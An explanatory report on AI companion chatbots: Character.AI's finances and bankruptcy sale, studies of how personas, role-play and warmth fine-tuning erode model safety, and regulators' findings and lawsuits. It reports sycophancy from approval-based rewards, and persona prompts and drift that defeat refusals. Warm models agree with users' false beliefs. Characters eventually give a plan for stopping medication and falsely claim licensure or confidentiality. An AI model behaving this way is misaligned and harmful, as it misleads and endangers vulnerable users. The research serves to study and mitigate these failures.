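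One cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI says this data is often useful but that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI launched it anyway because users in live tests had rated it favorably.

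In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI trained ChatGPT for user approval rather than time spent. Chai's results suggest that the difference matters. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict four-star ratings, conversations became only 1.2% longer, which is within the margin of error. Training it to predict whether the chat would continue had a large effect. Users can leave after a reply they like or stay to argue with one they dislike. The GPT-4o episode therefore shows that companions aren't the only chatbots that learn from what users reward, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations.

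OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of after a week. It may do less for someone who depends on a chatbot, because that person could report being satisfied for years.

### What two hours a day is worth

Character.AI had the engagement that Chai's researchers were trying to create, but it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 is the US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The chief executive's sworn declaration describes in unusual detail what a companion service earns and spends.

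Rijo reports that monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Even if every subscriber were on the cheaper plan, at $4.99, there would be only about 560,000 subscribers, under 5% of the 12 million monthly users. Advertising began in mid-2025, and monthly revenue from it rose from about $0.5 million to $2.5 million. Total revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, and the company was still losing $8–9 million a month.

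Computing was the largest problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the declaration: $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure averages about $7 million a month, so even after large cuts the company spent more on computing than its total revenue. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month.

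With 12 million users, the service earned about 44 cents per user per month and spent about 58 cents on computing. If each user spent two hours a day on the service, an hour of chat brought in around 0.7 cents and cost about 1 cent in computing. These averages suggest that the service lost money on each extra hour a typical user spent chatting, but they are rough, since some of the computing went on training and the heaviest users may also be the most likely to pay.

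How a company charges affects whether it benefits from longer conversations. Each message from a flat-fee subscriber adds to the company's costs, so the most profitable subscriber renews each month but rarely chats. Advertising income grows with time spent on the app, so Character.AI gained a stronger reason to prolong sessions when it moved into advertising. At the time of its 2023 paper, Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, which made long conversations an opportunity to sell subscriptions.

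The farewell study can't show whether advertising makes companions clingier, because it covered only five commercial apps and the results were mixed. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads at the time. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates of clingy replies to goodbyes, and Chai had the lowest.

Cost may affect how these products behave as much as engagement does. To save money, Character.AI switched to open models, cut staff and used cheaper chips. A company under this pressure will be tempted to use a smaller model, which may miss a hint of distress that a better one would catch. If its characters then did badly in a safety test, a critic might blame a decision to exploit users when the cause was the need to cut computing costs. OpenAI and Google also face high costs, but as the journalist Jason Koebler argues in the 404 Media article, large AI companies can raise more money or subsidise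 chatbots from other businesses.

Lawsuits and regulators added to Character.AI's financial problems. The company listed legal costs as one cause of the bankruptcy in its filings, but Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without those costs. Mobile revenue for companion apps in general, however, reached $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

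### Disney's bid and the sale

Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The year before, it had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over the use of Disney characters. According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), the licence covers code for training and safety but not user data or finished models, so Disney would not take over users' existing companions.

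The app went to a separate bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which the venture fund Octave Fund I set up in November. The bidder first offered $10 million in cash and raised its offer to $24.7 million at the auction on 1 December. Character.AI values the bid, including the bidder's other commitments, at over $32 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million at the time of filing.

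As of 5 December 2026, Character.AI is still operating under its existing owner. The court still has to approve both deals, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* gives 31 December as the expected completion date. The sale, to which 42 state attorneys general had objected, excludes under-18s' accounts. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform for $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration. Either buyer would take on a service that costs more to run than it earns, and would have to earn more from each user or spend less on each reply.

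## What playing a character does to a model's safety

Character.AI's operator has to choose a model, write its standing instructions and probably train it further on role-play. Each of these choices could make the replies less safe, and testing the finished service can't separate their effects. Researchers can isolate each effect by changing one thing about a model and asking it the same questions before and after. They do this with research models, so a platform's filters and stored memories can't affect the results.

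### Changing only the instructions

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change. HumaneBench, a test from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, gives a model 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The model responds under three conditions: by default, when told to put people's wellbeing first, and when told to disregard it. Scores run from −1 to 1 and cover eight principles, including respect for the user's attention and support for healthy relationships.

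Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports that all 14 models in the first round scored above 0.5 by default. Telling them to protect users raised scores by an average of 17%. When told to disregard wellbeing, 10 of the 14 (71%) went from helpful to actively harmful, and only three kept to the principles. In a later round of 15 models, the news site ForkLog again counts 10 that turned harmful, while Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, names four that withstood the instruction: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

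Google built Gemini as a general assistant, but a prompt can make it sound like an AI girlfriend. The researchers gave Gemini 3 the harmful instructions and asked how it would reply to a user who wanted to know whether it had feelings. According to Rumage, it replied that this user was different from everyone else, and asked whether they felt a spark too.

The harmful condition is closer to an operator or character creator writing a manipulative card than to a user steering a model. The researchers meant it to simulate users, for instance those expressing loneliness, but a lonely message doesn't tell the model to ignore anyone's wellbeing. Few cards are as explicit as this condition, so the 71% figure is better read as a measure of how little protection remains when the instructions are hostile. That protection clearly varies by model, so a companion company has a reason to choose its model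 carefully.

Instructions to play a harmful character can have an even larger effect. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play someone likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without them. But the prompts were designed to defeat the models' safety training, unlike an ordinary card such as the pirate captain's.

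### Training a model on one character

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each on the dialogue of a different character. The characters come from RoleBench, a public dataset that includes Stephen Hawking and Freddy Krueger.

The average role-play score, which measures how closely the wording of a reply matches a reference answer, rose from 19.62 to 27.32. The safety score, which is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 98.46 to 74.78. The test set, AdvBench, has 520 requests, so the original model failed to refuse about 8 of them and the average character about 131.

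A reply can count as a failure to refuse without being dangerous, as when a character boasts for a paragraph but reveals nothing useful. But some replies were clearly bad. In the example behind the paper's title, the model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, justifies harmful actions in his usual playful tone.

The average also hides very large differences between characters.

| Character | Refusal rate after fine-tuning | Share of training data flagged as risky |
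|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger | 23.5% | 40.4% |
| Gaston | 44.7% | 41.3% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% | 19.7% |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% | 27.2% |

Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, and Zhao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of neutral dialogue. The average fall in safety could therefore have come from fine-tuning of any kind. But if that were the whole explanation, the model playing Queen Catherine should have lost about as much as the one playing Freddy Krueger, and it lost less than five points.

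The training data may explain why villains do worse. The researchers read the lines flagged as risky and found that Gaston's were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest of his dialogue, while Hawking's were the lines least like him. Learning Hawking's voice is therefore compatible with giving careful answers, but learning Gaston's makes them less likely. It probably also matters that a polite refusal would be out of character for Freddy Krueger, so a model that has learned his voice well has learned not to write one.

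### How safety-aware training works

The flags in the table come from the researchers' proposed remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It finds the training examples most likely to do damage and limits how much the model can change on them. No human has to label anything. The original model assigns a probability to each training answer y, given its question x, under three conditions: with no system prompt, with the character's profile, and with the profile plus unsafe instructions. SaRFT then computes two scores:

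role score = log [P(y | x, profile) / P(y | x)]

unsafe score = log [P(y | x, profile + unsafe instructions) / P(y | x)]

SaRFT flags an example if its unsafe score is higher than its profile score. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 with no prompt, 4 in 1,000 with the profile and 8 in 1,000 with the unsafe instructions. The profile score is log 4 ≈ 1.4 and the unsafe score is log 8 ≈ 2.1, so SaRFT flags the example. Both scores are relative to the same no-prompt probability, so SaRFT flags an example whenever the unsafe instructions make the answer more likely than the profile alone does.

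Training then minimises

loss = (error in imitating the character, on all examples) + λ × KL(new model ‖ original model, on flagged examples)

The second term is the same penalty as in preference training, applied only to the flagged examples, and λ sets its strength. The results below are averages over ten characters, and the refusal rates cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal rate: original / ordinary fine-tuning / SaRFT | Role-play score: original / ordinary fine-tuning / SaRFT |
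|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1 / 73.0 / 87.1 | 21.5 / 26.6 / 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 / 81.3 / 92.0 | 18.8 / 26.4 / 26.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 / 91.4 / 95.2 | 19.9 / 28.6 / 28.7 |

SaRFT recovers more than half of the lost refusals on each model with almost no loss in role-play performance. Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty rather than from the scoring used to select training examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to a random set of LLaMA's training examples of the same size, the refusal rate was 82.9%. This recovered about 10 of the 14 points that SaRFT did, although role-play was slightly worse. A company that found SaRFT too complicated could get much of the benefit by choosing the examples at random.

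They also tried methods that leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and adjust how it picks its words. The strongest of these, ROSE, brought LLaMA's refusal rate back to 94.5%, but the model lost more than half of its role-play gains.

### One model, many villains

Character platforms can't train a separate model for each of their millions of characters. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the more realistic case of one model learning many roles. They argue that safety trades off against faithful role-play.

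The first piece of evidence for a trade-off between safety and role-play, a comparison of nine general models, is weaker than it looks. The comparison converts each model's two scores into shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for one always means a smaller share for the other. A chart of these shares would show a trade-off even if the best role-players were also the safest models.

In a better, controlled experiment, they labelled 21 of RoleBench's 95 characters as villains and trained LLaMA-3-8B on mixtures containing between 0% and 50% villain dialogue. As the share rose, scores on offensiveness and bias got steadily worse, while knowledge of the roles and imitation of their style improved. But the safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they measure how well a model recognises an offensive or biased reply, which may differ from how often it writes one.

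Tang and colleagues attribute the danger to what they call risk coupling, a match between the user's question and the villain's history. A model playing the Joker can discuss philosophy fairly safely, but a question about his methods can prompt it to give dangerous details. The researchers' method trains the model to write two numbers before each reply, rating how faithful to the character and how safe the reply should be, and then to write a reply that fits them. A second stage trains it further on questions closely tied to the 21 villains, keeping only the safer answers.

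On LLaMA-3-8B, the two stages together raised the safety score from 0.550 under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.649, and the role-play score from 0.593 to 0.633. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the first stage improved both scores. The second raised safety to 0.722 but lowered role-play below its score under ordinary fine-tuning. Safety and role-play therefore trade off in some cases, but ordinary fine-tuning is far from the best available compromise.

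### Training a model to be warm

Villains are an extreme case, and many people who want a companion want a kind one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether kindness also causes problems. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The models didn't play a character and still identified as AI assistants.

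The researchers asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, in medicine. Error rates also depended on what the user added to the question.

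| What the user's message contains | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user is feeling down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. According to the abstract, errors increase by 10 to 30 points, but the averages for plain questions are smaller, so the upper end must describe particular models and conditions.

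The controls make this the most convincing of the training experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the result. Warm replies were shorter, but the error rate was still 7 points higher after controlling for length. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score dropped. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, but it is hard to think of another difference that would produce this pattern.

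Telling the models to be warm reduced their accuracy less, and less consistently, than training them to be warm. But when the user stated a false belief, one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points.

The warm models refused about as often as the originals on AdvBench, the test on which Zhao and colleagues' characters did so badly. One likely reason is that Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in their training data. A company that tested its new warm companion only on harmful requests would find nothing wrong. But warmth training does the most damage to answers for people who are sad and mistaken about something, such as their medication, and these people aren't making harmful requests.

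The researchers suggest that the models learned this from human writing, where warmth and inaccuracy often appear together because people soften bad news and tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. They add that examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might teach a model to be warm without being inaccurate, but they didn't test this.

### Finding a character inside the model

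Training and prompting both change what happens inside the model as it writes. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait.

Chen and colleagues introduced a way of doing this, called persona vectors, in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The model produces one set of replies that show the trait and another that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

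v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Adding a multiple of the trait vector v to the model's activations as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also measure how far the activations point along v without changing them. Before releasing a companion chatbot, a developer could use this measurement to check whether fine-tuning had made it more sycophantic.

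Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, applied the idea to whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, and asked each role the same 240 questions under five different prompts. A judge removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

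The roles differed most along a similar dimension in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers, consultants and the model's default assistant character at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles. In Qwen, one of the models, the pirate was among the roles least like the assistant.

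Distance from the assistant is a risk factor for harmful answers but is not harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen each of the 275 roles, let it answer a harmless question, and then asked for something harmful. Harmful answers were very rare when the first answer was close to the assistant and became more common as distance increased. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character's morals matter too. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

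### What moves a model along the axis

A model can also drift from its assistant persona without a character card. The researchers gave the model they were testing no system prompt and had other language models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The model stayed close to that persona when asked for help with coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious.

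How close the model stayed to its assistant persona depended largely on the user's latest message. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model moved away from the assistant persona when users disclosed something painful or pressed it about its inner experience, and moved back when they asked practical questions. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a crooked information broker and answered every unethical question. After the user had asked for enough ordinary explanations, it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

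People bring coding problems to an assistant, which keep it in its usual character, but they bring painful feelings to a companion. A companion and an assistant with identical weights could therefore behave differently because of what their users talk about, even if neither had a persona.

In two of the researchers' case studies, the default assistant turned into a kind of companion by itself. Qwen promised a traumatised user that it would be with them forever and never ask them to speak to anyone else. Llama told a lonely user that it had never met anyone like them, and later encouraged their wish to leave the world behind. The researchers set up these cases to draw out worrying replies, so they illustrate what can happen but not how often it does.

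The proposed fix, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far from the assistant. At several layers, for every token, it replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2v and moves it back to 5. If the model is already at 6, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores for instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. In the replayed case studies, the capped models still offered comfort but also encouraged the user to talk to other people.

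None of those benchmarks measures role-play, which is what a companion company sells. Lu and colleagues observed that the capped model would still take on the information broker's role but steer the user towards legal alternatives, which might annoy someone writing a crime story. Capping could also make a character such as a pirate safe but very dull by keeping him too similar to a consultant.

### How far the results carry over to commercial services

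These experiments are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. Training on villains lowered safety scores in both studies that tried it, although one counted refusals and the other used multiple-choice questions. Warmth training raised error rates in all five models. A company that did either without precautions would probably get a similar result, but the size of the effect would depend on its model, data and safeguards, which outsiders mostly don't know.

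One reason for doubt is that Zhao and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and Character.AI has used far larger ones. Warmth training affected larger models too, though, since GPT-4o also made more errors after it. Another reason is that the HumaneBench results date from late 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

The methods also differ from commercial practice. Zhao and colleagues' Krueger model learned from Krueger's dialogue alone, whereas on a character platform the same model usually plays both Krueger and the kindly grandmother, with only the character card changed. Mixing the characters in one model could reduce the harm to safety or spread some of it to the grandmother. Ibrahim and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT conversations with unsuitable content removed, and they think the more intimate dialogue a companion company might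 use could have a stronger effect. They also note that companies may have better training methods, and that messages combining sadness with a factual question may be rare.

These experiments make it likely that role-play training and personas contribute to the 47-point gap in unsafe answers that Wei and colleagues found between character platforms and general models, because each can lower safety with everything else held fixed. However, the drop of about 24 points in refusals after role-play fine-tuning can't be treated as half of that gap, because the two studies used different questions and counted different things.

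A company could settle much of this for its own service. Character.AI now builds on open models, so its staff could ask the original and the further-trained version the same questions, or measure how far a popular character is from the assistant persona. Outside researchers would need access to the weights to do either.

### Can role-play be safe without refusing dark fiction?

A model can probably stay in character without revealing dangerous information. A bomb-maker in a story needs to be frightening, but the story almost never needs working instructions, so the model can withhold them without the reader missing anything. Refusal rates are a poor measure of this, because a judge that looks only for refusals can give full marks to a model that breaks character to refuse and none to one that stays menacing but reveals nothing dangerous.

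Existing methods sometimes make a model safer by softening the character it plays. When Tang and colleagues asked their safer Joker about remorse, he replied, "I never target innocent lives for fun". A Joker with that rule is a different character, though the researchers present the reply as a success. Likewise, when Lu and colleagues pushed Llama towards the assistant persona while it played a violent eco-extremist, it recommended boycotts. SaRFT's role-play scores don't rule out the same problem, since they measure overlap with reference answers rather than whether a villain is still frightening.

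Emotional harm is harder to prevent, because the role itself may be the dangerous part of the reply. A vampire who begs his lover never to leave is ordinary gothic romance, and most people who choose him want that. The same line could harm someone who has stopped seeing their friends. There is no dangerous information to withhold, and refusing the scene to everyone would spoil it for users who are in no danger. The model would have to recognise when a user is no longer playing, but the message that would have made this clear may have dropped out of its context window weeks ago.

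## Safeguards on companion services and the laws that require them

A model playing a character may not detect when the user is no longer role-playing, so a companion service needs safeguards outside the model. The service can screen messages and replies, check ages, show a crisis line, remind users that the character is an AI, or end the session. Until recently, no law required most of these safeguards, and outsiders could only guess which services had them.

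Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has collected some of the most detailed information on companion services' safeguards. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices requiring Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to answer questions about the safeguards they had from July to September that year. The table draws on eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The regulator did not test the companies' answers.

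| July–September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens users' messages for self-harm | All models | Some models | No | Half of its models |
| Screens replies for self-harm | All relevant models | Models it hosts itself | No | Some models |
| Directs users to help after a mention of self-harm | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
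| Confirmed user reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | No rule to break | 2 |

Character.AI is the only one of the four that reported all of these safeguards, though it has also faced several lawsuits over harm to young users. It is much larger than the others, and at the time it reported more than 20 million monthly users, or about 540,000 for each member of its safety staff. The 642 reports are very few for a service of that size, and they probably miss most harmful replies, because people who want such replies have no reason to report them.

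eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Character.AI accounted for most of that use, at 5% of all the children, while Chai had reached 1% and the other two less than that. The services with the weakest safeguards therefore had very few Australian children on them.

### Refusals trained into the model

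A trained refusal depends on how the model responds to the conversation, not on a separate trigger, so anything that changes the conversation can change whether the model refuses. Personas, role-play training and long conversations can all weaken refusals. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) cites an August 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

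OpenAI trains its own model to refuse, but companion companies often depend on refusal training done by other developers. About two-thirds of the models Character.AI was running in September 2025 came from other developers, as did more than half of Chai's and all of Chub AI's. These shares count models rather than messages, so they don't show which model most users were talking to. A company that adopts an outside model may not know what data its developer used or how much of the safety training remains after later fine-tuning.

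The four companies used different safeguards. Chai told eSafety that it used a "Family Friendly Score" in fine-tuning to penalise toxic replies. Nomi later added a hidden instruction to every companion's settings to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Chub AI chose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but it could not check whether they produced any.

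### Five therapist characters

Hengesbach and Winters tested how well Character.AI's safeguards work in long conversations. They work for U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, two advocacy groups that want stricter rules for chatbots. One researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters (four therapists and a psychiatrist). The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant and their doctor.

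Two of the five characters eventually supplied a plan for coming off the medication. When the user first suggested stopping, at the 48th message, one of the therapist characters asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later it praised the user's bravery. At the 68th message it warned against stopping suddenly and recommended getting a doctor's guidance, but by the 97th it was giving a schedule for reducing the dose. It later suggested forgetting "the professional advice for a moment". The psychiatrist character was still advising the user to talk to their real psychiatrist at the 92nd message, but it supplied a plan at the 149th.

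Hengesbach and Winters describe this as guardrails weakening over time. That is broadly right, although the therapist character's caution disappeared, returned and disappeared again. Both characters would have passed a test that ended when the user first mentioned stopping. All five characters also flattered the user and promised that the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to use what people write.

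The test shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Two out of five is consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. The researcher also kept returning to the idea of stopping the medication. The researcher didn't try the same conversation with a general assistant, so the result can't show that companions are worse. The characters ran on PipSqueak, a default model that Character.AI has since replaced twice.

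### Classifiers on messages and replies

A classifier scores text for a topic such as self-harm, and the service acts if the score passes a threshold. Some services use a list of banned words instead, which takes less computing power but misses misspellings, slang and hints. Checking the user's message can stop a dangerous request before it reaches the model, and checking the reply can also catch a harmful response to an innocent message.

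Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone at risk, and the classifier catches 90% of those messages but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Fiction often includes threats, grief and death, and if that raised the false alarm rate to 5% on a character platform, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Such a platform therefore has more reason than an assistant to set a high threshold for flagging messages, but a higher threshold misses more people in danger.

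In a related argument, Chai told eSafety that it avoids sentiment analysis, which judges whether text is positive or negative, because the method doesn't suit fiction. It tries to classify the user's intent instead. This is sensible, since a tragic love story is full of negative sentiment and someone planning to hurt themselves can sound calm. But intent is harder to judge than sentiment, especially from a short message.

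The services also respond differently to a flagged message. Chai passes it to another model trained to explain that the message is inappropriate, so the next reply comes from a model that isn't playing the character. Character.AI can block the reply and show a pop-up about its rules. Chai screens replies with a reward model. If it does this by generating several candidates and choosing the highest-scoring one (best-of-N), as in its 2023 paper, the screening doesn't help much when every candidate is bad.

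None of the four companies gave eSafety a numerical error rate for its tools. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording them, and Chai rated its tools high, medium or low. Character.AI said it relied on other measures, including precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases caught). "All models" in the table therefore means only that a filter was running, whether or not it worked well.

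### Adult-content settings and age checks

General assistants mostly restrict sexual content, but many companion services include it as part of the product. Chai and Chub AI let users turn adult content on or off, and Nomi let them shape a companion's "inclination" and boundaries. Character.AI filtered sexual content for everyone, with stricter filters for under-18s.

A switch protects children only if the service knows which users are children. In the period eSafety examined, all four services relied on users to state their age, on app store ratings, or both. Apple's ratings applied only when a parent had turned on parental controls. Chai took no action even when it found that a user was under its minimum age. Before Chub AI withdrew from Australia, people there who searched for some restricted companions saw a message telling them to use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

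Age checks matter more than any other safeguard for children because many of the others depend on them. Character.AI's version for under-18s had its own model, stricter filters and fewer characters. A 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date would have had none of these protections. Stronger checks require an identity document or estimate age from a photo or behavior. They cost money, wrongly exclude some adults, and collect sensitive data from people who may be using the service for sexual role-play.

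Companion services and assistants are also taking different approaches to teenagers. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Teens, so it needs to sort younger users into a safer product. Character.AI has closed open-ended chat to under-18s and needs to keep them out, which gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age because telling the truth means losing access altogether.

### Crisis referrals

When a user mentions suicide or self-harm, a service can show a helpline number or instruct the model to suggest one. Character.AI told eSafety that it did this for all users whose messages matched a list of terms. In the under-18 version, a classifier also checked the replies.

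A list of suicide-related terms will miss people who don't use them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI character. According to his family's lawsuit, his last message asked what the character would say if he could "come home right now", and the character urged him to do so. None of those words would be on such a list. To see what he might have meant, someone would have needed the earlier conversation, in which his family say he had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

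eSafety lists Chai among three services that didn't direct users to help when they detected self-harm, but also reports Chai's statement that its replacement model provided "resources and de-escalation". The regulator doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both accounts might be accurate if the model sometimes offered support without naming a service to contact.

A crisis message also interrupts the story, so a companion company has a commercial reason to use it sparingly. If a helpline appears every time a character dies, users will learn to dismiss it. Assistants have less of this problem, but their referrals can still be unreliable. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, cites a test by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October. ChatGPT had failed to reliably recommend a hotline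 or professional to teenagers in crisis.

### Reminders and time limits

Character.AI tells users, in a line below every text chat, that they are talking to an AI and should treat everything it says as fiction. Therapist characters also come with a warning that they are not licensed professionals, but it disappears once the user starts chatting. Characters can also contradict both warnings. Hengesbach and Winters found one that claimed to be licensed and another whose public profile described it as licensed, even though the company's rules ban characters that give medical advice.

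Reminders that a chatbot is not human work best for people who believe it is, and many companion users already know they are talking to software. In a 2025 Family Online Safety Institute survey cited by eSafety, 42% of young Americans said that the chatbot felt human, which is different from believing that it is human. A notice every few hours can't do much about that feeling, though it might help a child or an adult who has started to lose touch with reality.

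A time limit doesn't require the service to understand the conversation, so users can't easily get around it with clever wording. But they can open another app, and a limit stops harmless stories as well as harmful ones. In 2025 Character.AI notified users under 18 after an hour on the service but let them continue. It also prompted adults to return. After Hengesbach and Winters finished testing, the company emailed them to say that "Therapy bot" had sent a message, with a link back to the chat.

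Time limits are likely to affect companion chatbots more than assistants, because people usually leave an assistant when their task is done. Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on the service, so even a generous limit would reduce ordinary use.

### Character.AI in court

Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to her son's death. She also sued Google, which had by then rehired the company's founders. The family of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13, later brought a similar case. Both families allege that the characters had sexually explicit and abusive conversations with the children and failed to intervene when the children disclosed suicidal thoughts.

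On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it did so in late November. Hengesbach and Winters point out that this came only after several lawsuits. On 7 January 2026 news broke that the company had agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's and the Peraltas'. The terms weren't immediately public. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

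Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and both founders the next day. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the service encourages suicide and self-injury and exposes minors to sexual conduct. It also alleges that users under 18 can easily get around the ban on chat by giving a false birth date. They can still use Stories, a feature in which characters talk to each other, and the state says Stories includes explicit and romantic material.

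Kentucky alleges that Character.AI lacks parental controls and adequate filtering, but the company told eSafety that in mid-2025 its under-18 version had parental controls, filters on messages and replies, and a narrower choice of characters. The company also says that it now checks users' ages and that it introduced these checks in Australia in early 2026. Both accounts could be partly true, since the filters may exist but be inadequate.

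In October 2026 Kentucky released previously redacted parts of the complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly insulted a user worried about their weight and told them to starve, and encouraged another who was considering self-injury. In March 2025 one user emailed the company's help centre about a character's hostile replies, some of which urged suicide. If the allegations are accurate, these conversations took place well after the Garcia lawsuit gave the company notice of the danger.

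Kentucky says that some of the users were children but doesn't give their ages, and a few extracts aren't enough to determine how often such replies occurred. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behavior, but that is weak evidence that the company has fixed the problem, because one journalist's test could easily miss a rare failure.

General assistants face similar claims. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

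### The first state laws

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs by sustaining a relationship. This definition could well include ChatGPT. The law defines an operator as anyone who makes such a system available in the state.

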